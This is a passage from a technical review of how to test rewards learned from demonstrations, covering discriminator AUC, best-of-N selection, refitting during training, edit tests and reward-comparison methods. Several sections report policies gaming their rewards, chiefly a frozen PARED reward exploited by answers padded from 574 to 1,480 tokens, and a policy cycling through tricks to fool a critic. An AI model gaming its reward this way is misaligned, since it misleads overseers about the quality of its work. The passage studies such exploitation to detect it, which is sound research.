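|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum in the normal model | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.77 |
| Gain, Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | +6.0 | +8.1 | +9.9 | +10.5 | +11.3 |
| Gain, Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +1.4 | −0.2 |

The second reward helps when choosing between two answers but not when choosing among sixteen. Its ranking may be roughly right for ordinary answers and wrong for the few with the highest scores, which a larger pool is more likely to contain. This would be mild over-optimisation, even though the policy isn't being trained. The decline is about as large as the margins of error in these experiments, so it could be partly noise. Still, a single correlation may not describe a reward well enough, because best-of-N with a large N depends almost entirely on how the reward ranks the highest-scoring answers.

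Random choice is also a weak standard when better methods are available. For questions with a definite answer, one alternative is a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer among the samples. Selection by reward beat the majority vote in 12 of 18 settings with three samples, but the majority vote did better in 13 with sixteen samples. Weighting each vote by the reward was usually better than either method alone. Majority voting can't be used for open-ended requests like those in PARED, because the answers can't be grouped by their conclusion.

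### Labelled accuracy as a predictor of best-of-N

Reward models trained on preferences have been around for longer, and a large-scale study has compared their test scores with their best-of-N performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a benchmark of how well reward models recognise the better answers to a prompt. It also reports results from using 113 reward models to select answers on seven other evaluations, covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and following instructions. The average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average performance after selection, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation in that performance between reward models.

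The benchmark's factual questions correlated most strongly with performance after selection, and its mathematics questions were especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding. Two other parts, Focus and Ties, correlated less strongly. The paper attributes this to the fact that they test skills the seven evaluations don't directly measure. A labelled test therefore seems to predict performance after selection best when its questions resemble the intended use.

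The 0.87 correlation can't be applied to held-out separation, because the benchmark labels answers by quality, not by source. It was also measured across reward models with a wide range of scores, and correlations tend to be weaker among models that are all good. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation among top models between scores on the original RewardBench and results after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model differently from best-of-N, but this result is a reason for caution even with labelled accuracy.

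### Measuring within-policy ranking directly

The direct remedy is to test the reward on the policy's own answers. An evaluator can sample several answers to each held-out prompt, ask someone who knows the task which of two is better, and count how often the reward scores the preferred answer higher. A hospital with years of recommendations but no comparisons could ask its doctors to compare a few hundred pairs, which is much less work than labelling enough pairs to train a reward.

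How many labels this takes depends on which answers one compares. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.15, roughly what PARED's current pooled win rate implies, and there are sixteen answers per prompt. Under the normal model with error-free labels, an 80% chance of detecting that the reward is better than guessing, at the usual 5% significance level, would require approximately the following:

| Pair to be labelled | Expected agreement with the reward | Pairs needed |
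|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 55% | 850 |
| Highest-scoring and a random other answer | 58% | 300 |
| Highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answer | 65% | 90 |

Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers takes the fewest labels to test whether the reward ranks the policy's answers at all. But a reward could pass that test just by giving low scores to broken or incoherent answers, which doesn't help much if most of the sixteen are sound. Comparing the highest-scoring answer with a random one takes more labels but is closer to what best-of-N will do.

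The labelled set should contain no expert answers. If the expert were 1.63 standard deviations above the policy in both reward and quality, a reward with $\rho=0$ would still have a correlation of 0.40 with quality in an equal mixture of expert and policy answers. That correlation would come entirely from the difference between the expert and the policy, and the reward would be useless for choosing among the policy's answers.

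## What happens to separation when a policy is trained against the reward?

Training usually lowers a reward's separation score, because the policy learns to write whatever the reward scores highly. A separation score measured before training covers only the completions the policy wrote at that point. By the end of training, the policy may write very different completions, and the reward may rank them wrongly.

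### Why a good score expires

A reward can pass the check and then fail in training. Suppose the policy rambles for 1,500 tokens in one answer out of 1,000. The reward scores every rambling answer above every expert answer, but in all other pairs it ranks the expert's answer higher 87.5% of the time. The AUC is 0.999 × 0.875, or 0.874, so the fault lowers it by only about 0.001. A test set with 400 policy completions has a one in three chance of containing any rambling answers.

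Reinforcement learning then makes rambling answers more common, because they earn the highest scores. If they grow to 90% of the policy's output, the AUC falls to 0.1 × 0.875, or about 0.09, even though the reward hasn't changed. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy may not prevent this. The current version of PARED uses a penalty weight of 0.01. With that weight, a reward advantage of 0.1 would raise the share of rambling answers from 0.1% to 96% at the exact optimum.

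In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) compare a learned reward's average error on its data with the regret of a policy trained on that reward, which is how far the policy falls short of the best one under the true reward. They prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward with that error to produce a policy with high regret, and penalising distance from a reference policy does not remove the problem. This can happen because average error gives little weight to behaviour that is rare in the data, and training can make that behaviour common.

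The standard measurements of over-optimisation are older and come from rewards learned from preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one (a measure of how far the policy has moved), the gold score in reinforcement learning roughly followed

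$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

Held-out accuracy predicts this decline poorly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also used a synthetic setting and found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs and the performance of the policy trained on it. Rewards with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Held-out separation is probably an even worse guide, because its labels don't record quality.

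### A frozen reward that failed

The current version of PARED includes a run in which a policy exploited its reward. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT on 4,000 demonstrations. SFT had already brought its answers close to those of the expert, GPT-5.1. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a discriminator for each of two audiences, then froze both discriminators while the policy trained for 1,250 steps.

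Both discriminators favoured length. The coefficient on length was 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, and the coefficients on its square were 2.75 and 0.88. With the products of length and the two quality ratings included, but not those of length and topic, the published coefficients imply the following for an answer that grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens while its ratings stay the same:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Odds of "expert" multiplied by |
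|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, helpful and safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 15 |
| Child, helpful and safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7 |
| Child, safe refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 29 |

The policy could therefore earn much more reward just by writing more, and its answers did grow, from an average of 574 tokens over the first 50 training steps to 1,480 over the last 50. The reward $\log D$ can't rise above zero, so each extra token adds less as $D$ approaches 1. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of four answers, so the longest answer can still get a clear advantage when all four score close to zero.

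At the last logged evaluation, the AUC was 0.094 for adults and 0.057 for children, or 0.076 on average, so the policy's answer scored higher than the expert's in about 92% of pairs. The expert's answers and the reward had not changed, so the whole reversal came from the policy's new text. A language model's judgements of the answers gave no sign that the three-billion-parameter policy had overtaken GPT-5.1 at the behaviour GPT-5.1 was demonstrating, despite the policy's higher reward scores. The trained policy won 58.1% of its non-tied comparisons with the original Qwen model, while the SFT model it started from had won 79.0%.

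The frozen reward had probably never separated expert from policy completions much better than chance, even before training. A matching run with a refitted reward used the same procedure for its first fit, and its AUC began at 0.522. A check before training would therefore probably have flagged the frozen reward, but it would also have flagged the matching run, which produced the best policy in the study.

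A reversed AUC also doesn't prove that the policy has become worse. In the first version of PARED, whose reward had no length feature, the AUC of the frozen reward also fell below 0.5 when training started from the SFT model. Yet the trained policy won 88.4% of decided comparisons against that SFT model, slightly more than the 86.2% with a refitted reward. A reversed AUC shows that the reward no longer ranks the expert above the policy, but showing that the policy has exploited an error requires other evidence, such as answers nearly three times as long as before.

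### Refitting the reward as the policy changes

The alternative is to refit the discriminator during training. PARED does this once for each batch of new completions, after five warm-up steps. Half of the fitting weight stays on the initial data, and the other half goes to policy completions from the last 30 steps and the demonstrations for the same prompts, with the weight of each falling by 10% per step. Refitting changes only the discriminator's coefficients, not the topic model.

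Refitting counteracts exploitation because it changes what a feature indicates. Once the policy writes longer answers than the expert, great length becomes evidence that the policy wrote the text, and the next fit gives it less reward. The two runs from the SFT model compare as follows in the current version:

| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens, first 50 steps | 574 | 553 |
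| Mean length in tokens, last 50 steps | 1,480 | 648 |
| Distance from expert lengths, adult / child, in tokens | 948 / 987 | 174 / 133 |
| Final AUC, adult / child | 0.094 / 0.057 | 0.546 / 0.533 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The distance in the third row is the average change in length needed for the policy's answers to match the expert's distribution of lengths. When the judge compared the two trained policies directly, the policy trained against the refitted reward won 84.2% of decided comparisons (95% interval 81.0% to 87.0%).

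Refitting limited the drift in length, but the distance from the expert's lengths still grew from about 31 tokens to 154, averaged over the two audiences.

In control runs without the length feature, a frozen reward did almost as well as a refitted one from the SFT model, with win rates of 83.7% and 84.6%. The judge assessed these runs in a separate batch, so their win rates are best compared with each other. The large gap therefore appears only when the reward includes length, which supports the explanation that the policy exploited length.

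The second control kept length but started from the original Qwen model, without SFT. The frozen reward did not cause the same failure here. The policy's lengths ended within about 92 tokens of the expert's for adults and 53 for children, close to the figures for the refitted run. In a direct comparison, the refitted run won 53.4% (interval 48.9% to 57.8%), so neither was clearly better.

One possible reason is that the original model began further from the expert, so it could earn reward by improving its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. At the end of training, the frozen reward still ranked the expert higher in 57% of adult pairs and 66% of child pairs. The SFT model had fewer improvements left to make, so length may have been its easiest way to gain reward. If so, the run from the original model might also have gone wrong with more training, but this has not been tested with a longer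 run.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast with a discriminator that reads the full text. The method trains a student model to produce answers that a discriminator can't distinguish from those of a stronger teacher. When Ye and colleagues trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the student began to exploit it within a few hundred steps by writing far longer answers than the teacher's. A discriminator trained alongside the student stayed stable for thousands of steps. Two different kinds of discriminator thus failed in the same way when frozen, and length was the weakness in both.

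Refitting replaces the reward tested before training within a few steps, and by the end the coefficients may be very different. A good initial score therefore applies only to the reward used at the start of training.

### Does a higher starting score lead to a better policy?

PARED's six main runs with refitted rewards allow a rough comparison. They cover two policies, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B, and two sets of prompts. The UltraFeedback demonstrations come from DeepSeek-V3.2 and are written for a single adult audience. All win rates are against the original version of the same policy, so a policy with no training would score 50%.

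| Policy and prompts | Starting point | AUC at start | Last logged AUC | Win rate before PARED | Win rate after PARED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | Original | 0.831 | 0.684 | 50% | 72.1% |
| Gemma, HH-RLHF | Original | 0.810 | 0.796 | 50% | 51.7% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | Original | 0.723 | 0.639 | 50% | 71.7% |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | SFT | 0.522 | 0.539 | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Gemma, HH-RLHF | SFT | 0.531 | 0.519 | 50.1% | 61.8% |
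| Qwen, UltraFeedback | SFT | 0.610 | 0.579 | 56.1% | 66.6% |

A researcher who trained only when the starting AUC was at least 0.7 would have done the three runs from original models, including the Gemma run that barely improved, and skipped the three runs from SFT models, all of which improved.

Across the six runs, the starting AUC correlates at about −0.4 with the final win rate but at about +0.3 with the improvement in win rate. Neither correlation is strong evidence, because there are only six runs, and they cover only two policies, two prompt sets and one judge. SFT also changes both the starting AUC and how much the win rate can still improve.

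Win rates against a common opponent also don't show which trained policy is better. In the first version of PARED, a policy trained from the original model won 84.6% of comparisons against that model, while the SFT model won 81.1%. When the judge compared those two policies directly, the first policy won only 31.7%. Wiliński and colleagues compared Gemma policies directly in the current version, and the policy trained from the SFT model won 65.9% against the SFT model. Most of that gain came from the child audience.

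The gains are more even for Qwen on HH-RLHF. Training the SFT model against the reward raised its win rate from 71.9% to 80.1% for adults and from 85.8% to 91.5% for children. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT alone had a win rate of 57.9%, while PARED reached 64.6% starting from the original model and 65.5% starting from the SFT model trained on those demonstrations.

As with best-of-16, the gains may owe more to the quality ratings among the features than to the demonstrations. One baseline tests this. Wiliński and colleagues used the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward, without a discriminator. They also ran direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward. In each pair, the expert's answer counted as preferred and a stored answer from Qwen as rejected. These are the win rates on HH-RLHF:

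| Training | Qwen, original | Qwen, SFT | Gemma, original | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 50% | 79.0% | 50% | 50.1% |
| Average of the two ratings | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

The simple average of the ratings did far better than PARED, which uses discriminator weights learned from demonstrations, on Gemma from both starting points. This was despite PARED's reward separating the original Gemma model from the expert with an AUC of 0.810. The two methods did equally well on the original Qwen model. PARED was clearly better only for Qwen after SFT, where training on the average made the policy worse than it had been.

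### Reading the AUC when the reward keeps changing

With a refitted reward, researchers can follow the AUC throughout training. The AUC should fall towards 0.5 if the policy is learning to match the expert. But it can also be near 0.5 because the discriminator is too weak to find the remaining differences, or because the policy has collapsed into a narrow way of writing. For example, the AUC is 0.5 if the policy gives every prompt the same answer and that answer's score equals the expert's median score.

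A second measure of the difference can help to distinguish these cases. Wiliński and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the features of the completions without a classifier. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the features of two random expert completions, and $y$ and $y'$ those of two random policy completions. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

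where $k$ is a similarity score that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, completions are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero.

From the original models, both measures fell. From the SFT models, they gave different pictures:

| Run from SFT | AUC, start to last | MMD², start to last |
|---|---|---|
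| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 0.522 to 0.539 | 0.0075 to 0.0236 |
| Gemma, HH-RLHF | 0.531 to 0.519 | 0.0047 to 0.0079 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.610 to 0.579 | 0.0073 to 0.0112 |

In the first run, MMD² tripled but the AUC hardly changed. In the last two, the policy's features moved away from the expert's while the AUC moved closer to chance. Someone watching only the AUC would have concluded that these policies stayed as close to the expert as before, or came closer.

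PARED's refitting may be part of the explanation, because half of the weight stays on the initial data and the discriminator is never fitted to the current policy alone. A new discriminator, fitted only to the final policy's completions and the demonstrations, might have separated them better. MMD can also respond to differences that the discriminator's squares and products miss. However, Wiliński and colleagues reset the scale of $k$ at every evaluation, so a change in MMD² partly reflects a change in the measure. For Qwen on HH-RLHF, though, the growing difference in length confirms that the policy moved away.

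All three policies still won more comparisons after this training. A closer overall match with the expert's features can't explain their improvement, and an AUC near 0.5 did not show that the policies had finished learning.

For tasks with definite answers, Fanconi and colleagues propose that discriminator accuracy near 50% is meaningful only if the policy also answers more held-out questions correctly. If the learned reward rises or discriminator accuracy falls without a lasting gain in correct answers, the reward no longer tracks performance on the task. They found this more often with dense rewards, which score every token, than with sparse ones.

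The largest failure was the dense reward for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. The policy reached 38.4% accuracy, less than half of what the sparse reward achieved and well below the 70.1% from SFT. Stopping too late does not fully explain this, because the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy in each run.

The AUC did not reveal the difference. On its own policy's answers, the dense reward distinguished correct from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.71, against 0.70 for the sparse reward. But their calibration differed, with an average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency of 45 percentage points for the dense reward and 8 for the sparse one. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that scoring every token amplifies the discriminator's mistakes and makes the policy's reward noisier. The effect is not universal, as Qwen3-4B reached 89.6% on the same problems with the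 dense reward, compared with 76.6% from SFT.

Several steps are meant to keep joint training stable. The discriminator trains alone for 250 steps, then gets three updates for each policy update, and it learns from a store of the 50 most recent batches. Token rewards are also limited in size, but in a test on a smaller Llama model this made little difference, with accuracy between 52% and 58% whether the limits were tight, loose or absent.

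### Comparing answers in pairs

As a jointly trained policy improves, its completions become harder for the discriminator to tell from the expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes this problem for a critic (its term for the discriminator) that sees one answer at a time. As the policy approaches the expert, the critic ends up guessing. The policy then gets a reward of 1 or 0 more or less at random, so it can't learn from the reward which answers were better.

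The RARO method uses the same language model as critic and policy. The critic sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons about them, and then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. It earns 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ for a tie. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ for a tie.

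The critic's tie reward, $\tau_{\text{crit}}$, sets how confident the critic should be before it chooses. If it assigns probability $p\geq 0.5$ to the first answer being the expert's, choosing that answer has an expected reward of $p$, so a tie is better whenever $p<\tau_{\text{crit}}$. With $\tau_{\text{crit}}=0.55$, one of the values Cai and colleagues tried, the critic should choose only when it is more than 55% sure. When it can't distinguish the answers, the policy gets a fixed reward of $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ instead of one that depends on a random guess. This makes the training signal less noisy but somewhat ambiguous, because a weak critic will also declare many ties.

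Cai and colleagues removed the parts of RARO one at a time and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Without the shared model | 39.4% |
| Without ties | 38.6% |
| Without comparison in pairs | 36.9% |
| Without reasoning by the critic | 35.9% |
| Without stored past answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the drops in the first few rows could be due to chance. The drop without stored answers is harder to attribute to chance. Without them, the policy cycled through a fixed set of ways to fool the critic, which stopped detecting old ones as it learned to detect new ones. Half of the critic's comparisons therefore use answers from earlier in training. PARED's fitting data always includes the initial policy's answers, which serves a similar purpose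 to some extent.

Cycling makes any single measurement of separation unreliable. A critic that has just learned to detect a trick will separate expert from policy completions well until the policy finds a new one, even if the policy's overall quality stays the same. When Cai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write poems, the policy's and critic's rewards both oscillated, as did the validation score, though it rose overall. With GPT-5 as the judge, the trained model eventually won 25.0% of comparisons with the expert poems, compared with 5.9% after SFT.

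### Good separation with little to learn from

A reward can also separate the expert from the policy perfectly and still give the policy nothing to learn from. If it gives every expert answer 1 and every policy answer 0, its AUC is 1, but all the policy's answers get the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for favouring one over another in training.

The general point follows from the formula for the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$. For a single prompt, with $\bar r$ as the policy's average reward, the gradient is

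$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the policy gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward among the policy's answers multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the reward. If the policy's answers all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero. The expert's scores do not appear in the gradient formula.

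*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a theory of reward models in training. It proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning extremely slow if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal rewards, and that a less accurate model whose rewards vary more can do better in the same training time. This variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one language model well may work poorly for another. GRPO's normalisation within each group reduces the slowdown, but it also amplifies noise and can't help when the rewards are identical.

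The two-door BabyAI level in the GRACE experiments shows the same problem outside language. The original reward was correct but varied too little for the agent to learn from, while the rewritten one gave credit for partial progress. Both versions would pass a test of whether the reward recognises finished expert attempts.

Low variance might also explain why PARED did so little for the original Gemma model. The AUC only fell from 0.810 to 0.796, and the gap between the model's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings and the expert's hardly changed. Training on the plain average of the two ratings raised the model's win rate to 68.4% under the same settings, so the model could learn under them. But the spread of rewards within each group of four answers would be needed to tell whether the reward varied too little, or varied enough but pointed the wrong way.

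## Which further tests cover what separation misses?

A reward can pass the separation check because it favours longer answers, or despite giving its highest scores to a few bad ones. Other tests check for such faults directly. The simplest need only some edited text, while the most demanding is a short training run.

### Editing one property at a time

Separation doesn't show which good properties a reward responds to, because they tend to occur together in held-out data. A tester can find out by changing one property of a completion and scoring both versions with the frozen reward. Adding an error should lower the score, while rewording the completion without changing its meaning should hardly affect it.

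The invented rule from the autumn-leaves example, "6 × helpfulness + 2 × length − 5", gave the demonstration a $D$ of 0.71. Adding 500 tokens of repetition raises the length feature by 0.24 and the rule's result by 0.49. If the helpfulness rating stays at 0.90, $D$ rises to 0.80. Padding raises $D$ unless it lowers the helpfulness rating by more than 0.08. With two weights, we could calculate this without an experiment, but for a neural network that reads raw text, making the edit is much easier than inspecting the weights.

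Testing whether the reward detects errors added to a text takes few pairs, because each pair compares a text with an edited version of itself. If the errors had no systematic effect on the reward, the original would score higher in at least 60 of 100 pairs only about 3% of the time.

Joselowitz and colleagues recovered rewards from models trained to avoid toxic text, then tested how those rewards scored edited sentences. They changed a sentence's structure while keeping its meaning, added toxic words to harmless sentences, and removed toxic words from toxic ones. With the good rewards, restructuring usually changed the size of the score but not its sign. Adding toxic words made the score negative, and removing them raised it. With the poor rewards, the score hardly changed after any of the edits.

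The same experiments show why a tester needs both edits that should change the score and edits that shouldn't: a reward that gives everything the same score would pass any test that measures only stability. When Joselowitz and colleagues added random noise, the poor rewards seemed robust only because their scores were so large (around 410 for the smaller model) that the noise made little difference.

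Fanconi and colleagues used edits to ask whether a reward can locate a mistake. They took correct solutions to GSM8K maths problems, altered one operator or number in the reasoning, and left the final answer unchanged. Their dense rewards score every token and their interval rewards every fifteenth. They took the largest drop in reward from one token to the next as the estimated position of the error. The table gives the share of errors located, with the chance level in brackets:

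| Model used for the reward | Dense, within one token | Dense, within seven tokens | Interval, within seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

The highest figure is 86.1%, but guessing would locate 56.0% of the errors. The dense Llama reward locates 65.8% within one token, compared with 12.1% for guessing, which is stronger evidence that the reward responds to the mistake itself.

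These results probably overstate how well the rewards would locate other mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues trained the discriminators on solutions with flipped signs and altered numbers, which are nearly the same edits as those in the test. The procedure also selects a position in every solution, because there is always a largest drop in reward. It therefore doesn't measure how often the reward drops sharply where nothing is wrong.

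Locating errors well did not guarantee a useful training signal either. The interval Llama reward located the most errors, but the policy trained on it reached only 67.6% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 66.6% for SFT. The policy trained on the sparse reward, which scores only the last token and so can't locate errors, reached 80.6%.

The main weakness of controlled edits is that they cover only the properties someone thought to change. Edited text can also read unnaturally, and the reward may respond to that instead of the intended change. A tester can check for this by using the same method to make harmless edits, such as replacing a correct number with an equivalent expression.

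### Scoring the reward on independent preferences

Edits show what a reward responds to, but not whether its overall ranking matches people's judgements. The tester can check this using pairs of answers that people have already compared, provided nobody used those comparisons to fit the reward. With a public collection of comparisons, the tester only has to score the answers.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, did this for a reward learned from demonstrations. They labelled each demonstration "preferred" and the policy's answer to the same prompt "rejected", then fitted a reward to these pairs and trained the policy on it. They repeated both steps with the new policy's answers. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and both the policy and the reward started from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model.

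They then measured the reward's accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs, where guessing would score 50%:

| Category | Starting model | Reward after round 1 | Reward after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Hard chat | 50.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

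The average rose by almost 14 points, so the reward learned something from the demonstrations that agrees with other people's labels. But accuracy on safety fell to about the level of guessing, possibly because ordinary dialogues contain few refusals to learn from. Separation on held-out UltraChat prompts could not have revealed this problem if those prompts contain few unsafe requests. The benchmark average alone would not have revealed it either.

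Zeng and colleagues also fitted a reward to 10,000 summaries written by a larger model and tested it on human comparisons of summaries. Its accuracy rose over successive rounds. The reward had not been fitted to these comparisons, but they were not fully independent of it. The larger model had been trained on human preferences for the same summarising task, so its summaries could have passed some information about those preferences to the reward.

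Public benchmarks also consist of answers that other models wrote, so a tester still needs some labelled pairs from the policy.

### Looking for false positives

Even a reward that agrees with people on most pairs can be wrong about the answers it scores highest. The AUC doesn't reveal this, because it averages over all thresholds. An AUC of 0.88 means that the average expert completion scores below 12% of the policy's completions. This could happen in very different ways:

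- 12% of the policy's completions score above every expert completion, and the other 88% score below all of them.
- 12% of the expert's completions score below every policy completion, and the other 88% score above all of them.

The AUC is 0.88 if 12% of policy completions score above every expert completion and the rest score below them all. Training will then make that 12% more common, which is harmful if they are bad. The AUC can also be 0.88 when the highest scores all belong to expert completions.

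A policy completion may score high because it is one of the policy's best answers. The high score is a false positive only if the answer is bad, and finding that out requires judging its quality.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (a different paper with the same main title), developed a method to address this problem in robotics. Their reward comes from a vision-language model that receives a video and a description of the task, and should return 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. In a simulated nut-assembly task, the model often returned 1 too early. An agent trained on these rewards received more and more reward but never completed the task.

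Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the vision-language model unchanged and rewrites the instruction before any policy training. It uses three to ten demonstrations, with each moment labelled as complete or incomplete. Cutting a demonstration off at every time step produces many short clips, most of them showing an unfinished task. Another vision-language model reads the current instruction, its error rates and some of the clips it got wrong, and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the new version if it increases

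$$\mathrm{TNR}+0.01\cdot\mathrm{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that get 0, and TPR is the share of finished clips that get 1.

With a weight of only 0.01 on TPR, the search will give up many true successes to remove a few false ones. An instruction that makes the model return 0 for every clip gets a score of 1.00, which is higher than the 0.99 for an instruction that recognises every success and wrongly accepts only 2% of the unfinished clips. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovered once it had reached an always-0 instruction, so they ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

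On a task that involves picking up a can and placing it, the selected instruction changed the error rates as follows:

| | Original instruction | Selected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished clips wrongly rewarded | 26.1% | 0% |
| Finished clips rewarded | 100% | 68.8% |

Suppose these rates also held for a new policy that succeeds in 1% of its attempts. Under the original instruction, only about 4% of the rewarded attempts would be real successes. Under the selected instruction, every rewarded attempt would be a real success, although about three in ten successes would go unrewarded. The selected instruction would be much better for a policy that is just starting to learn.

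Demo2Reward raised policies' success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tabletop tasks and outperformed all the other vision-language rewards in the comparison. When the task was pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real robot to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to that of a robot trained with a hand-written success criterion. The real-robot result comes from a single task with three training runs.

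The 0% is unreliable because it comes from the same clips that the search used to choose the instruction. The clips also show only unfinished stages of attempts that went on to succeed. A policy in training will fail in other ways, such as dropping the can beside its target, and the demonstrations contain no examples of these failures.

For a language model, the simplest version of this test is to score many of the policy's completions and have someone read those with the highest scores. A sample of about 3,000 completions has a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 1,000. Only the top 50 or so need reading, because a fault that training will amplify should be among them. However, the test can find only faults that the current policy already produces.

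### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

If the correct reward were known, one could compare the learned reward with it directly. Simply correlating their scores can be misleading, because two rewards can differ a lot in their numbers and still favour the same behaviour. In robotics, the standard example is potential-based shaping, which changes a reward $r$ to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s),$$

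where $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation, $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards and $\Phi$ any function of the situation. Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting point, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

When a whole answer counts as one action, shaping amounts to adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt. Here is an invented example:

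| | Reference reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, three answers | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Prompt 2, three answers | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

The two rewards rank the answers to each prompt identically, but their correlation across all six answers is −0.75. Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the correlation raises it to 1.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) applies this idea to tasks with many steps. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, by Wang, Ou and colleagues, describes EPIC as removing the effect of shaping from both rewards and then correlating them over a fixed set of steps. STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) generalises EPIC and has stronger theoretical guarantees.

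Both methods measure how far one reward is from another, so they need a reference reward. Anyone learning a reward from demonstrations usually lacks one. The methods remain useful in synthetic experiments, where researchers choose the correct reward. One could also compare two learned rewards, such as those from before and after a refit. That would show how much the refit changed the reward, but not whether the new reward is better.

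Wang and colleagues try to avoid the need for a reference with their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. It replaces the reference reward with a series of policies whose order of quality is known. The inputs are attempts by an expert and attempts by a worse policy from the same starting points. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate the worse attempts. This is the bottom of the series.
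2. Estimate from the expert's attempts how valuable each action is in each situation, assuming the expert acts from then on.
3. Repeatedly shift the policy towards actions with higher estimated values, saving versions along the way. If the estimates are exact, each version is better than the one before.
4. Let each saved policy act, add up the rewards it earns under the learned reward, and compare the resulting ranking with the known order.

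The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the learned reward puts the policies in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. Wang and colleagues tested it on a grid world with a locked door and on a simulated running robot, using rewards they had deliberately made worse. They compared it with an existing measure that checks only whether a reward agrees with the pairwise preferences between better and worse attempts:

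| Reward being tested | Pairwise measure, both tasks | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid world) or random (robot) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

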